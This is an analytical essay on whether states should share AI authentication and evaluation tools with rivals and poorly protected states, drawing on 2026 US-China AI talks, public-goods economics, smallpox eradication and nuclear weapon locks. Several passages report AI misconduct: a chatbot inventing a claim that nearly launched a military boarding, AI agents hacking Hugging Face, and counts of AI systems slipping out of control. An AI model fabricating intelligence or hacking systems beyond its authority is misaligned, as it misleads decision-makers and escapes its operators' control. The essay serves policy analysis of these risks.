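# Sharing AI Safety and Authentication Tools with Rivals and Weaker States: The Weakest-Link Problem

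## The problem, the tools and the states involved

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends mainly on the least protected participant. In AI safety, the participants are states and the companies that build and run AI systems. A nuclear-armed state that mistakes a forged attack warning for a real one may start a war that kills people far outside its borders. If a state lets anyone run a powerful AI model untested, a group there may use it to make a pathogen. Better-equipped states would suffer in both cases, so it is in their own interest to share tools that could prevent these disasters. Here, "giving state" means the state or company that shares a tool, and "recipient state" means the one that receives it.

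Suppose four well-protected states each have a 0.1% chance per year of setting off a global disaster, and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the yearly risk to everyone is 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.95), or about 5.4%. Halving the risk in all four well-protected states lowers that total by about 0.2 percentage points, while halving it in the fifth lowers it by about 2.5. With these made-up numbers, the four gain far more safety from a dollar spent in the fifth state than from one spent at home, provided that spending reduces risk by a similar proportion in both places. Real risks may differ from this example, and a tool that works in one country may go unused in another.

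### The tools

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. A provenance record is signed information, attached to a message, image or video, about who made it and whether anyone altered it. A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made an image, recording or text. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations that matter most here measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers.

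Each of these tools has different gaps. A signature can verify only signed material, and a missing signature is a warning sign only if the recipient knows that the real sender signs everything. Detectors can examine unsigned material, but they give estimates that can be wrong. Evaluations test models, so a government can't use them to check whether a video of a foreign president is genuine.

### Deceived, careless and hostile actors

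"Weak" here means poorly protected, not behind in AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the US-China talks from a Chinese technology site, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 rating points, enough to win about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. A country can be that close to the frontier and still have poor safeguards. The choice of tool depends on how the lack of protection would lead to harm.

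A *deceived* actor wants to avoid disaster but acts on false information. The typical case is a nuclear-armed state that cannot tell a forged order or video from a real one. The best-documented recent case involves the United States. In Huxiu's account of a CNN report from September 18, 2026, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot that spring, during the conflict with Iran, to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the resulting report, the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board it. A senior analyst then reread the report and concluded that it had no basis, and the military called off the operation. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter.

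In that episode, a real analyst passed on a real report containing a claim the chatbot had invented. Nothing was forged, so a signature would have checked out, and a detector could at most have shown that AI wrote the text, which the analyst already knew. An evaluation of how often the chatbot invents facts in intelligence work would have been more useful. Forgeries and false claims from a state's own software call for different tools, even though the leader makes the same mistake in both cases.

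A *careless* actor builds or hosts powerful models without finding out what they can do, though it does not want a disaster either. Companies in rich countries can be careless too. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organization, of 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Such counts depend heavily on what people report and how broadly loss of control is defined, but they do suggest that a shortage of testing is a problem well beyond the poorest states.

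A *hostile* actor intends the harm, or accepts it as a consequence of pursuing something else. Safety tools do little to prevent this harm because they only provide information, and their owner decides what to do with it. A deceived government that learns a video is fake has a reason to stand down, and a careless one that learns its model can help design a pathogen has a reason to restrict the model. A hostile government has no such reason and may misuse the same information. It can adjust its fakes until a detector passes them, or run a dangerous-capability test to find the most dangerous model. Tools that can be used for both protection and harm are called dual use.

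Still, sharing a tool with a hostile actor's targets can hinder the actor's plans, even if the actor itself receives nothing. If India and Pakistan could each verify the other's crisis messages, a third party would find it harder to start a war between them with a forgery.

A state sharing tools cannot always tell which kind of actor it is dealing with, and one government may be careless about its companies' models, vulnerable to deception in a crisis, and hostile in cyberspace all at once. Bessent has spoken of China both as a partner in managing shared risks and as the source of "dangerous" models used in cyberattacks. It therefore makes more sense to decide whether to share a particular tool for a particular danger than to make one decision about a whole country.

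### Could a fake start a nuclear war?

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, described how a nuclear state could be deceived in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025). In the most extreme version, a deepfake (a convincing AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording) persuades the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy's first strike is under way. In a variant, an AI-reliant intelligence system falsely reports that an enemy is mobilizing. The leader has minutes to decide, and waiting seems to risk losing the state's weapons before they can be launched. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship resembles the false-alarm variant, at much lower stakes.

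People who doubt that AI will start a nuclear war reply that no leader would launch because of one video. Satellites and radars detect missiles independently, and a fake clip does not change their readings. Nuclear states have also survived worse false alarms. In 1979 a training scenario running on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked the sensors and found nothing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. A country with missile submarines at sea can also wait before responding, since a first strike would not disarm it. On this view, human judgment is the safeguard, and the ship episode was a success because a person caught the error.

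The reply is convincing for the United States and Russia, which have many sensors and large submarine forces. It is much less convincing for North Korea or Pakistan, which have fewer independent ways to check a warning and more reason to fear losing their weapons early. And the senior analyst caught the chatbot's error only after the aircraft were in the air. A fake that cannot cause a launch on its own might still lead a state to move its forces, and the other side's sensors would then accurately report a real mobilization. That indirect path seems more plausible, and a quick way to authenticate a message or a video would help there.

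### A "permissive action link for AI"

The proposal to share AI safety and authentication tools is modeled on the sharing of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorization. The United States shared its knowledge of these locks with some countries and withheld it from others. The idea of a "permissive action link for AI" appears to go back to Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on AI.

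The comparison with permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on nuclear weapons, captures the motive for sharing well, because a rival's weapon that no rogue officer can fire makes everybody safer, including the rival's enemies. It fits some of the tools better than others. Signatures are the closest match because they also check authority before something happens. A detector has no unlock code and blocks nothing, and an evaluation is more like a safety inspection than a lock. A PAL is also built into the weapon and works whether or not the soldier agrees, whereas someone has to choose to run an AI evaluation and then act on the result.

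### For and against sharing with rivals

Zhang and Du argued in October 2026 for narrow cooperation between rivals that does not require them to trust each other. A narrow deal is attractive because each side can keep it out of self-interest. For example, a government that warns its rival about a runaway AI agent does so to keep the rival from mistaking the agent for an attack. It need not like the rival or believe it on any other subject.

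The 2026 talks between the United States and China give this position some support. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators excluded export controls on AI chips from the talks. According to Huxiu, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model), and Beijing answered the accusation but still came to the talks. Bessent later defended the two countries' understanding on military AI in similar terms, saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

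Some critics fear that talks help the rival, because exchanging ways to test models could teach it how to get stronger performance from its own models. They also fear that a slower, more careful United States could lose its lead. President Trump has shown some of this reluctance. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was unwilling to add new guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his rejection of global rules in November.

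In China, by contrast, the suspicion is that safety talk is a polite form of containment. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial nonetheless favored cooperation, with competition kept within limits.

Both worries have some basis, but neither applies equally to every tool. A rival would learn almost nothing about building stronger models from a shared format for signing crisis messages, and accepting one seems unlikely to hold China back. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is far more sensitive. The fear of containment applies most to what a giving state asks for in return, such as inspections or a promise to delay a model's release.

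### US-China contacts in 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI. During a round of trade negotiations with Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in that round the two countries' first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

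President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on September 26 the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Huxiu notes that all this came within days of CNN's story about the cargo ship, though neither government has connected the two.

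Little of the channel existed in practice. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu describes an underlying dispute over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side may set the threshold for both.

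China's negotiators hoped to settle such details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to Chinese state television. The possible topics it lists include a common classification of AI risks and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a government fails to report one. On November 10, Bessent said the United States hoped the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange is the closest item on either agenda to sharing evaluations.

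Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

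The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

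It is unclear whether the planned dialogue met at all in November. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation there as a session. But Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no session of the dialogue, and five days later a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November. There is no public sign that the two sides agreed on a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline or an exchange of tests. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

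## Testing whether the least protected state sets the risk

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not change any other country's precautions. How much that matters depends on how countries' separate efforts combine. Economists study this as a problem of public goods. A public good, such as a low risk of nuclear war, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can keep others from enjoying.

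### Three ways for efforts to combine

Economists traditionally took the supply of a public good to be the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the individual contributions and X is the amount everyone ends up with, the rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
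- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the sum rule, since each ton cut counts the same no matter who cuts it. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the dike along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so building any other stretch higher than that gives no extra protection. The search for a vaccine is a best-shot case, because one success serves everybody.

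The incentive to shirk depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, each member gains by letting others contribute, and under the best-shot rule that temptation is even stronger. Under the weakest-link rule, a shirker lowers his own protection along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer therefore expected communities to come closer to the ideal in weakest-link cases than in the other two. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

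Many real cases lie between the sum and the minimum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the earlier paper of the same title, gives a formula for them. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up with shrinking weights: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the minimum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, one more unit from the least protected of three states adds four times as much to the total as one more unit from the best protected, but both raise it.

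Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call these in-between cases "weaker-link" goods and consider them more common between countries than the pure minimum. Their examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a shared network. They also found that free riding can return in such cases. In one two-country example, a unit of effort costs 2 and the benefits of extra effort fall off quickly. If neither country chooses at random, the only stable outcomes have one country contributing a single unit and the other nothing. The contributor then gains a net 1 and the free rider 3, although each would gain 4 if both contributed two units. A country that takes precautions could therefore find that others do not match them.

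### Which AI dangers follow which rule

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI safety work by the same three rules. It places shared safety standards under the sum rule because they need broad participation. Its weakest-link category covers basic safety capacity and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, and its best-shot category covers breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended).

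Whether standards are a weakest-link problem is open to dispute. Writing a standard may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, but enforcing it looks more like a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with less burdensome rules, and one lax country is enough to give them somewhere to go.

Something similar is true of most of these tools. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, noted that developing a vaccine is probably a best-shot task, while immunization is probably weakest-link, since the poorer country's coverage determines how much infection remains in the world. Similarly, one good laboratory can write a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, and everyone can use it, but the test prevents harm only where somebody runs it.

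The assignments below are rough, and a change in technology could alter any of them.

| Danger or task | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a dangerous model | Weakest link | All copies are the same, so a thief needs only the worst-guarded one |
| Accidents with separately built models | Sum | Each developer adds its own chance of disaster |
| Forged messages between two nuclear states | Weakest link, for that pair | The channel works only if both ends can sign and check |
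| Malicious software that spreads between networks | Weaker link | Every unprotected network helps it spread, the worst ones most |
| Inventing better tests and detectors | Best shot | One success can serve everyone |

A harder objection is that the least protected state may not be the one that sets the risk. Blomquist and colleagues also write that most risks may come from a handful of countries, and they worry that talk of a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers. A country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful models may have no safeguards and still be unable to cause a nuclear or AI disaster.

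A well-protected state can easily pose more risk than a poorly protected one if it runs many more AI systems. Suppose a careful state runs 100 powerful systems, each with a 0.05% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a careless state runs two, each with a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, from the careful state and about 2% from the careless one, even though each of the careless state's systems is twenty times as dangerous. Safety tools do the most good where the total risk is high and still easy to reduce, which could be in California, where many leading AI companies are based.

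### A calculation with nine states

Suppose the total risk from each of nine states is known. Eight each have a 0.1% chance per year of setting off a global disaster, and the ninth has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, as in the earlier five-state example, the combined risk is 1 − (0.999⁸ × 0.98), or about 2.8% per year. Halving the ninth state's risk lowers this to about 1.8%, while halving the risk from each of the other eight lowers it only to about 2.4%.

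Modest changes to the numbers reverse this result. If the eight states each have a 0.4% risk instead of 0.1%, the total risk starts at about 5.1%. Halving the ninth state's risk lowers the total to 4.1%, while halving the other eight lowers it to 3.6%. The two options are about equal when the eight states have a risk of roughly 0.25% each, since their risks then add up to about as much as the ninth state's. Thirty states at 0.1% would also add more risk than one at 2%.

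With the original numbers, suppose the same budget could either halve the risk in all eight well-protected states or pay for tools in the ninth. The tools would have to cut the ninth state's risk by at least a fifth to be the better purchase. If officials there don't use the software and the risk falls by only a tenth, the total is still about 2.6%, and spending the money on the other eight states would have reduced it more.

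Independent accidents follow the sum rule. When the chances are small, the chance of at least one accident is nearly the sum of each state's chance. For eight states at 0.1% and one at 2%, that is about 2.8%. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk therefore lowers the total by almost the same amount in any state. The weakest state matters most only because it has more risk to remove, and perhaps because removing it there is cheap.

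A true weakest link arises when an enemy can choose where to strike. Say a group makes one attempt a year to steal a dangerous model, with a 20% chance of success against the worst-guarded holder and a 5% chance against each of the others. If the group knows which holder is worst guarded, the yearly risk is 20%, and better security at the other holders doesn't change it. Better security at the worst-guarded holder lowers the yearly risk until it reaches 5%. After that, the group would target another holder, so reducing the risk further requires improving security at all of them.

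Failures may also not be independent if many countries run the same model, because one hidden flaw could cause trouble in all of them at once. Training officials in the weakest country would do little about that flaw, which the model's developer is best placed to find. A state deciding where to send help needs to know whether it is worried about separate accidents, an attacker who picks its targets, or a shared defect.

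### When a rich state should pay

Simon Vicary argued in 1990 that some transfers for weakest-link goods "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote that remark and work out when it holds in a model of two countries with the same preferences but different wealth. Each country divides its wealth between private consumption c and a shared good G, and its well-being is A·c¹⁻ᵅ·Gᵅ, where A is a constant. The exponent α is the largest share of its wealth that either country would choose to spend on the shared good, so without aid, G cannot exceed α times the poor country's wealth, however rich the other country is.

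Suppose each country would spend up to a share α of its wealth on the good. The rich country gains from giving money to the poor one if the poor country owns less than α/(1 + α) of their joint wealth, which means the rich country is more than 1/α times as wealthy. It must be over ten times as wealthy if α is 10%, and over a hundred times if α is 1%. Past that threshold, the rich country does best to give just enough to raise the poor country's share to α/(1 + α).

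The gap has to be so large because the recipient spends only part of the money on the shared good. Jayaraman and Kanbur show that a donor has to consider how much of an extra dollar the recipient would spend that way. If the recipient would spend 10 cents, the donor must add 10 cents at home to match it, and so gives up $1.10 for 10 cents' worth of extra protection on each side. To justify the gift, an extra dollar of protection on each side would have to be worth $11 to the donor.

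In theory, giving equipment or software instead of money may not stop a recipient from diverting aid to other uses. A recipient that gets a free computer lab can cancel the one it was about to build and spend the savings on something else. The gift then has the same effect as cash, a result economists call neutrality. The argument fails when the recipient has nothing to cancel, as with a government that has no program for testing AI models.

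Relative skill matters too. According to Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Todd Sandler showed in 2002 that giving money can leave both countries better off than giving the good itself if the two are equally efficient at producing it. Donor and recipient are not equally efficient at producing AI evaluations, which is a good reason to send the finished test. Copying the test costs almost nothing, so the wealth thresholds above apply mainly to the staff and computers needed to run it. The main concern with sharing the test itself is that it could be misused.

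Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of aid, money and gifts in kind, on 140 students in New Zealand. In the main experiment, pairs of students played 30 rounds, one as the rich country and one as the poor, with 10 units of wealth between them. In each round they could make gifts, and then each divided what was left between private consumption and the shared good. The best equilibrium gave a shared level of 3. When the split was fairly even (6.25 to 3.75), money worked better, with an average level of 2.42 in the last 20 rounds, against 2.20 for gifts in kind. When it was very uneven (8.25 to 1.75), gifts in kind worked better, with 2.77 against 2.46 for money, largely because poor players spent too much of the cash on themselves.

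When donors could choose, they preferred gifts in kind whatever the split, even though money would sometimes have served them better. The students could not attach conditions to their gifts, which a real donor would try to do, so the results are weak evidence about aid programs. But they fit the theory's advice to send the tool and give cash more sparingly when the giving state and the recipient are far apart, as they are here.

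### Why large groups settle for less

Even the well-funded pairs in that experiment fell short of the best outcome, and larger groups have done much worse. In the best-known experiment on the subject, published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and 70 cents if they all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

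Nobody in this game gains by free riding on a group that has settled on 7. Yet the lowest number chosen in the first round was 4 or less in all seven groups, and within a few rounds it was 1 in every group. By the tenth round, about 72% of the players were choosing 1. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there. Large groups also moved up to high numbers when the experimenters removed the 10-cent charge, so that choosing a high number cost nothing.

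The problem was players' doubt about one another, which grows quickly with group size. If each player independently has a 90% chance of choosing 7, a pair succeeds 81% of the time and a group of 15 only 21%. A player who expects someone else to choose a low number does best to choose a low one too. Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer, in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, likewise found that players in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution, while in an ordinary game, where contributions are added together, they match what others contribute.

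Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, got results much closer to Hirshleifer's original optimism. Their players moved in sequence, and free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts. A player who has seen someone else make an effort has less reason to fear wasting his own.

Unlike Van Huyck's students, governments can talk, inspect each other's work and pay each other to take part. But the students all wanted the same outcome, and not all governments do. On balance, the experiments support starting with pairs or small groups of states that can watch one another, and making the tool free to adopt. A treaty for nearly 200 governments to raise their standards at the same time would face the conditions under which the large groups failed.

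### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the clearest case of Cold War rivals paying to protect weaker states because doing so protected the rivals too. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. The full campaign began in 1967, led at the WHO by an American, D. A. Henderson. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

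Both superpowers had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they still had to vaccinate their own people in case a traveler brought it back. The United States spent an estimated $150 million on this protection in 1968 alone, more than international donors gave to the entire campaign that made it unnecessary. According to the WHO's official history, donors gave about $98 million from 1967 to 1979, and the countries with smallpox spent about $200 million of their own.

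Much of the help came in kind. The Soviet Union donated around 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over two decades and the United States around 190 million. Freeze-dried vaccine kept well in hot countries, and health workers could learn to use the forked needle in minutes. The recipients supplied most of the labor. Under the theory of transfers, this is roughly the right division when one side is much better at making the product.

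The campaign also did not have to immunize every poor country to the same level, because teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. That approach stopped the virus even where many people had never been vaccinated. For AI, this again suggests looking for the dangerous systems before ranking countries by their safeguards.

In some ways, the comparison with smallpox makes AI cooperation look easier than it is. Smallpox left visible marks, so inspectors could tell whether a country was free of it, and donors could stop paying once it was gone. Nobody can eradicate dangerous AI models or forged messages in the same way. Smallpox vaccine is also of little use as a weapon, so sharing it carried little military risk.

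Even so, cooperation did not keep smallpox out of military hands. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who later moved to the United States, wrote that a Soviet team sent to help India with eradication brought back an especially virulent strain, which the program then developed as a weapon. A poor state that opens its AI systems to foreign testers would have similar reason to worry about what the testers take home.

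### Denying the means, or shielding everyone else

Equipping the weak state is only one option. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a resident of Anarchia can build a wall around his own land instead of depending on his neighbor. Brooks imagines a square island divided into two equal halves, so each owner's shoreline is as long as two sides of the square. An owner who also builds a wall across the middle builds three lengths instead of two, but floodwater from his neighbor's half can no longer reach him.

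By a rough estimate, the entire outer dike would take four lengths of wall, so a careful owner would rather wall himself off than pay for all of it. He should help his neighbor only if that neighbor can pay for at least half of the dike on his own side. But two separate enclosures would take five lengths in all, even if they shared the middle wall, so shielding can make sense for one owner and still be wasteful for the island.

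Whether a country can shield itself depends on the danger. Against AI-assisted pathogens, countries can stockpile vaccines and have DNA synthesis companies screen their customers. Against hacking, they can patch their software. These measures also work against attackers nobody has identified, an advantage over helping one particular state. But a shield that stops most pathogens may fail against a new one, and no country can shield itself from a large nuclear war, whose smoke could ruin harvests on other continents.

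Denial means keeping dangerous technology away from a state that might mishandle it, for example by withholding advanced chips or a model's parameters. It works only before the state has what it needs. No one can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Pakistan and North Korea already have nuclear weapons, so denial cannot protect their neighbors from a launch based on a false warning. The nuclear powers tried both denial and assistance as nuclear weapons spread.

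Equipping a state has costs of its own besides misuse. A recipient may take more risks because it feels safer, which economists call risk compensation. A government choosing between these options could ask four questions:

1. How much of the total risk comes from this state, counting both the dangerous technology it has and how well it controls it?
2. Does it still lack something essential to a disaster, and could others realistically keep it from getting that?
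3. Would a shield hold if the state failed completely, and what would it cost?
4. Would the tool cut the risk by more than the same effort elsewhere, after subtracting the harm it might do in the wrong hands?

The earlier case had India and Pakistan verifying each other's crisis messages. Both states already have nuclear weapons, and no outside defense would contain the effects of a nuclear war between them. A signature format costs little and has little use in an attack, so if forged messages are a real part of the risk, equipping both states is the obvious choice.

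A country that wants to build its first large AI data center but has no one to test the models still needs imported chips. Suppliers could withhold the chips until testing is in place, and then provide the tests along with them. Suppliers lose that bargaining power if the country instead runs open-weight models on computers it already owns. Help with testing could still be worthwhile there, but anyone else can download the same models, so vaccines, DNA screening and patched software would protect against far more of the danger.

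## Learning from nuclear weapon locks: what was shared, with whom and how

The history of nuclear weapon locks is the best-documented case of a state repeatedly deciding whether to help a rival prevent a disaster. Over almost fifty years, the United States faced that decision with the Soviet Union, France, China, Pakistan and Russia, and handled each one differently.

### From a coded switch to a lock inside the warhead

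Around 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO air bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On the runways they saw German and Turkish aircraft ready for takeoff, with live American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a teenage sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without orders, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

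In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American weapons in Europe. In the first electromechanical version, the crew plugged a portable controller into the weapon and entered four digits, which moved a switch in the arming circuit. A thief who tried one of the 10,000 possible codes every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours, so the lock mostly delayed unauthorized use. A skilled technician might have been able to wire around the switch without the code.

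Weapon designers made the codes harder to guess by lengthening them, first to six digits and later to twelve, and by limiting the number of tries. With a hypothetical limit of ten tries, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening a six-digit lock. Preventing a thief from bypassing the lock was harder. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory gave up on making an indestructible lock and instead tried to design a weapon that would stop working if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this was possible. Later designs bury the lock deep inside the weapon, and some wrap the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Cutting through the skin ruins the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

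The newer locks also accept different codes for unlocking a group of weapons, for training and for disabling a weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, lists two related features of some American weapons. A command disablement system lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. An active protection system automatically damages critical parts when it detects an intruder.

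American commanders resisted the locks at first. They came to accept them partly because they could scatter locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. The political scientist Peter Feaver has warned that locks encourage higher readiness for the same reason. The United States was slow to replace its mechanical combination locks, which were still on about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981.

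Nuclear weapon locks became harder to share as their design changed after 1962. A competent engineer could invent the 1962 lock, a coded switch, after hearing that one existed. Later locks were built into the warhead and had to fit its wiring and explosives, so explaining one properly meant explaining part of the bomb.

### Ding's argument

American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, yet they refused to share them with China in the 1990s, when the danger of war was much lower. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four episodes in which the United States was on the giving side. He explains the pattern of American decisions by how hard each technology is to teach.

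A state can share a simple safety device by describing the idea and leaving the recipient's engineers to work out the rest. This requires little trust, so Ding expects simple tools to reach even bitter enemies. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with experts and cannot get from documents alone. The recipient's engineers will have questions that nobody can list in advance, and any answer might reveal something about the giving state's weapons. Ding thinks officials will take this risk only if scientists from the two countries have already worked together long enough to trust each other and know what they can safely discuss.

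### The Soviet Union and France

Kennedy's advisers wanted Moscow to put locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. American scientists also raised the idea with Soviet colleagues at private meetings, while the two governments were working toward the hotline they set up in 1963. Nobody handed over a device or a blueprint. Soviet engineers, who had already built hydrogen bombs, needed little help to make a coded switch.

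The evidence for the American side of this case is solid, but it is much less certain that the Soviets built code locks because of the speeches. Later Russian accounts describe such locks on Soviet weapons but don't establish that the American hints were the reason. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers enough that they could have thought of locks themselves.

France, which is not among Ding's four cases, received technical guidance, not just an idea. Richard Ullman, a political scientist, revealed in 1989 that American scientists had been secretly helping the French nuclear program since the early 1970s through "negative guidance." French scientists explained what they planned to do, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. According to later accounts, this help extended to PALs. The Americans could say they had given away no designs, since every design came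 from France.

Even so, a series of hints can convey a lot. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so ten answers can be enough to pick one design out of 1,024. The French still had to be skilled enough to propose sensible designs and work out what was wrong with the bad ones. Negative guidance is therefore a poor way to help the least protected states, because a state with no program of its own would have no designs for the Americans to correct.

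### China's requests

Ding's second case covers 1990 to 1999, when China wanted PALs and the United States did not provide them. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes an earlier request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In 1982, three years after stepping down as head of the laboratory, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, avoided most of his hosts' questions about American weapons, and brought home a request for help with PALs. By Agnew's account, the Department of Energy refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, did not allow it, which he thought was very shortsighted.

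Contacts continued all the same. Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1988, and an American group visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories in 1990. Hecker went to China twice in 1994 and came to believe that its designers had concentrated on reliability and left safety to strict procedures. Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the surrounding explosive at a single point. His hosts told him they were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security.

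Hecker proposed a program between the two countries' laboratories that would start with general science and eventually include weapon safety. The State Department approved a much narrower program on nonproliferation and protecting nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, quotes a *New York Times* report that the Clinton administration withheld PALs from China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

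The narrow program lasted until 1999. That year a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought Chinese scientists had probably used it to guide their own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts. Congress ignored that advice, according to Hecker, and China cut off contact with the American laboratories.

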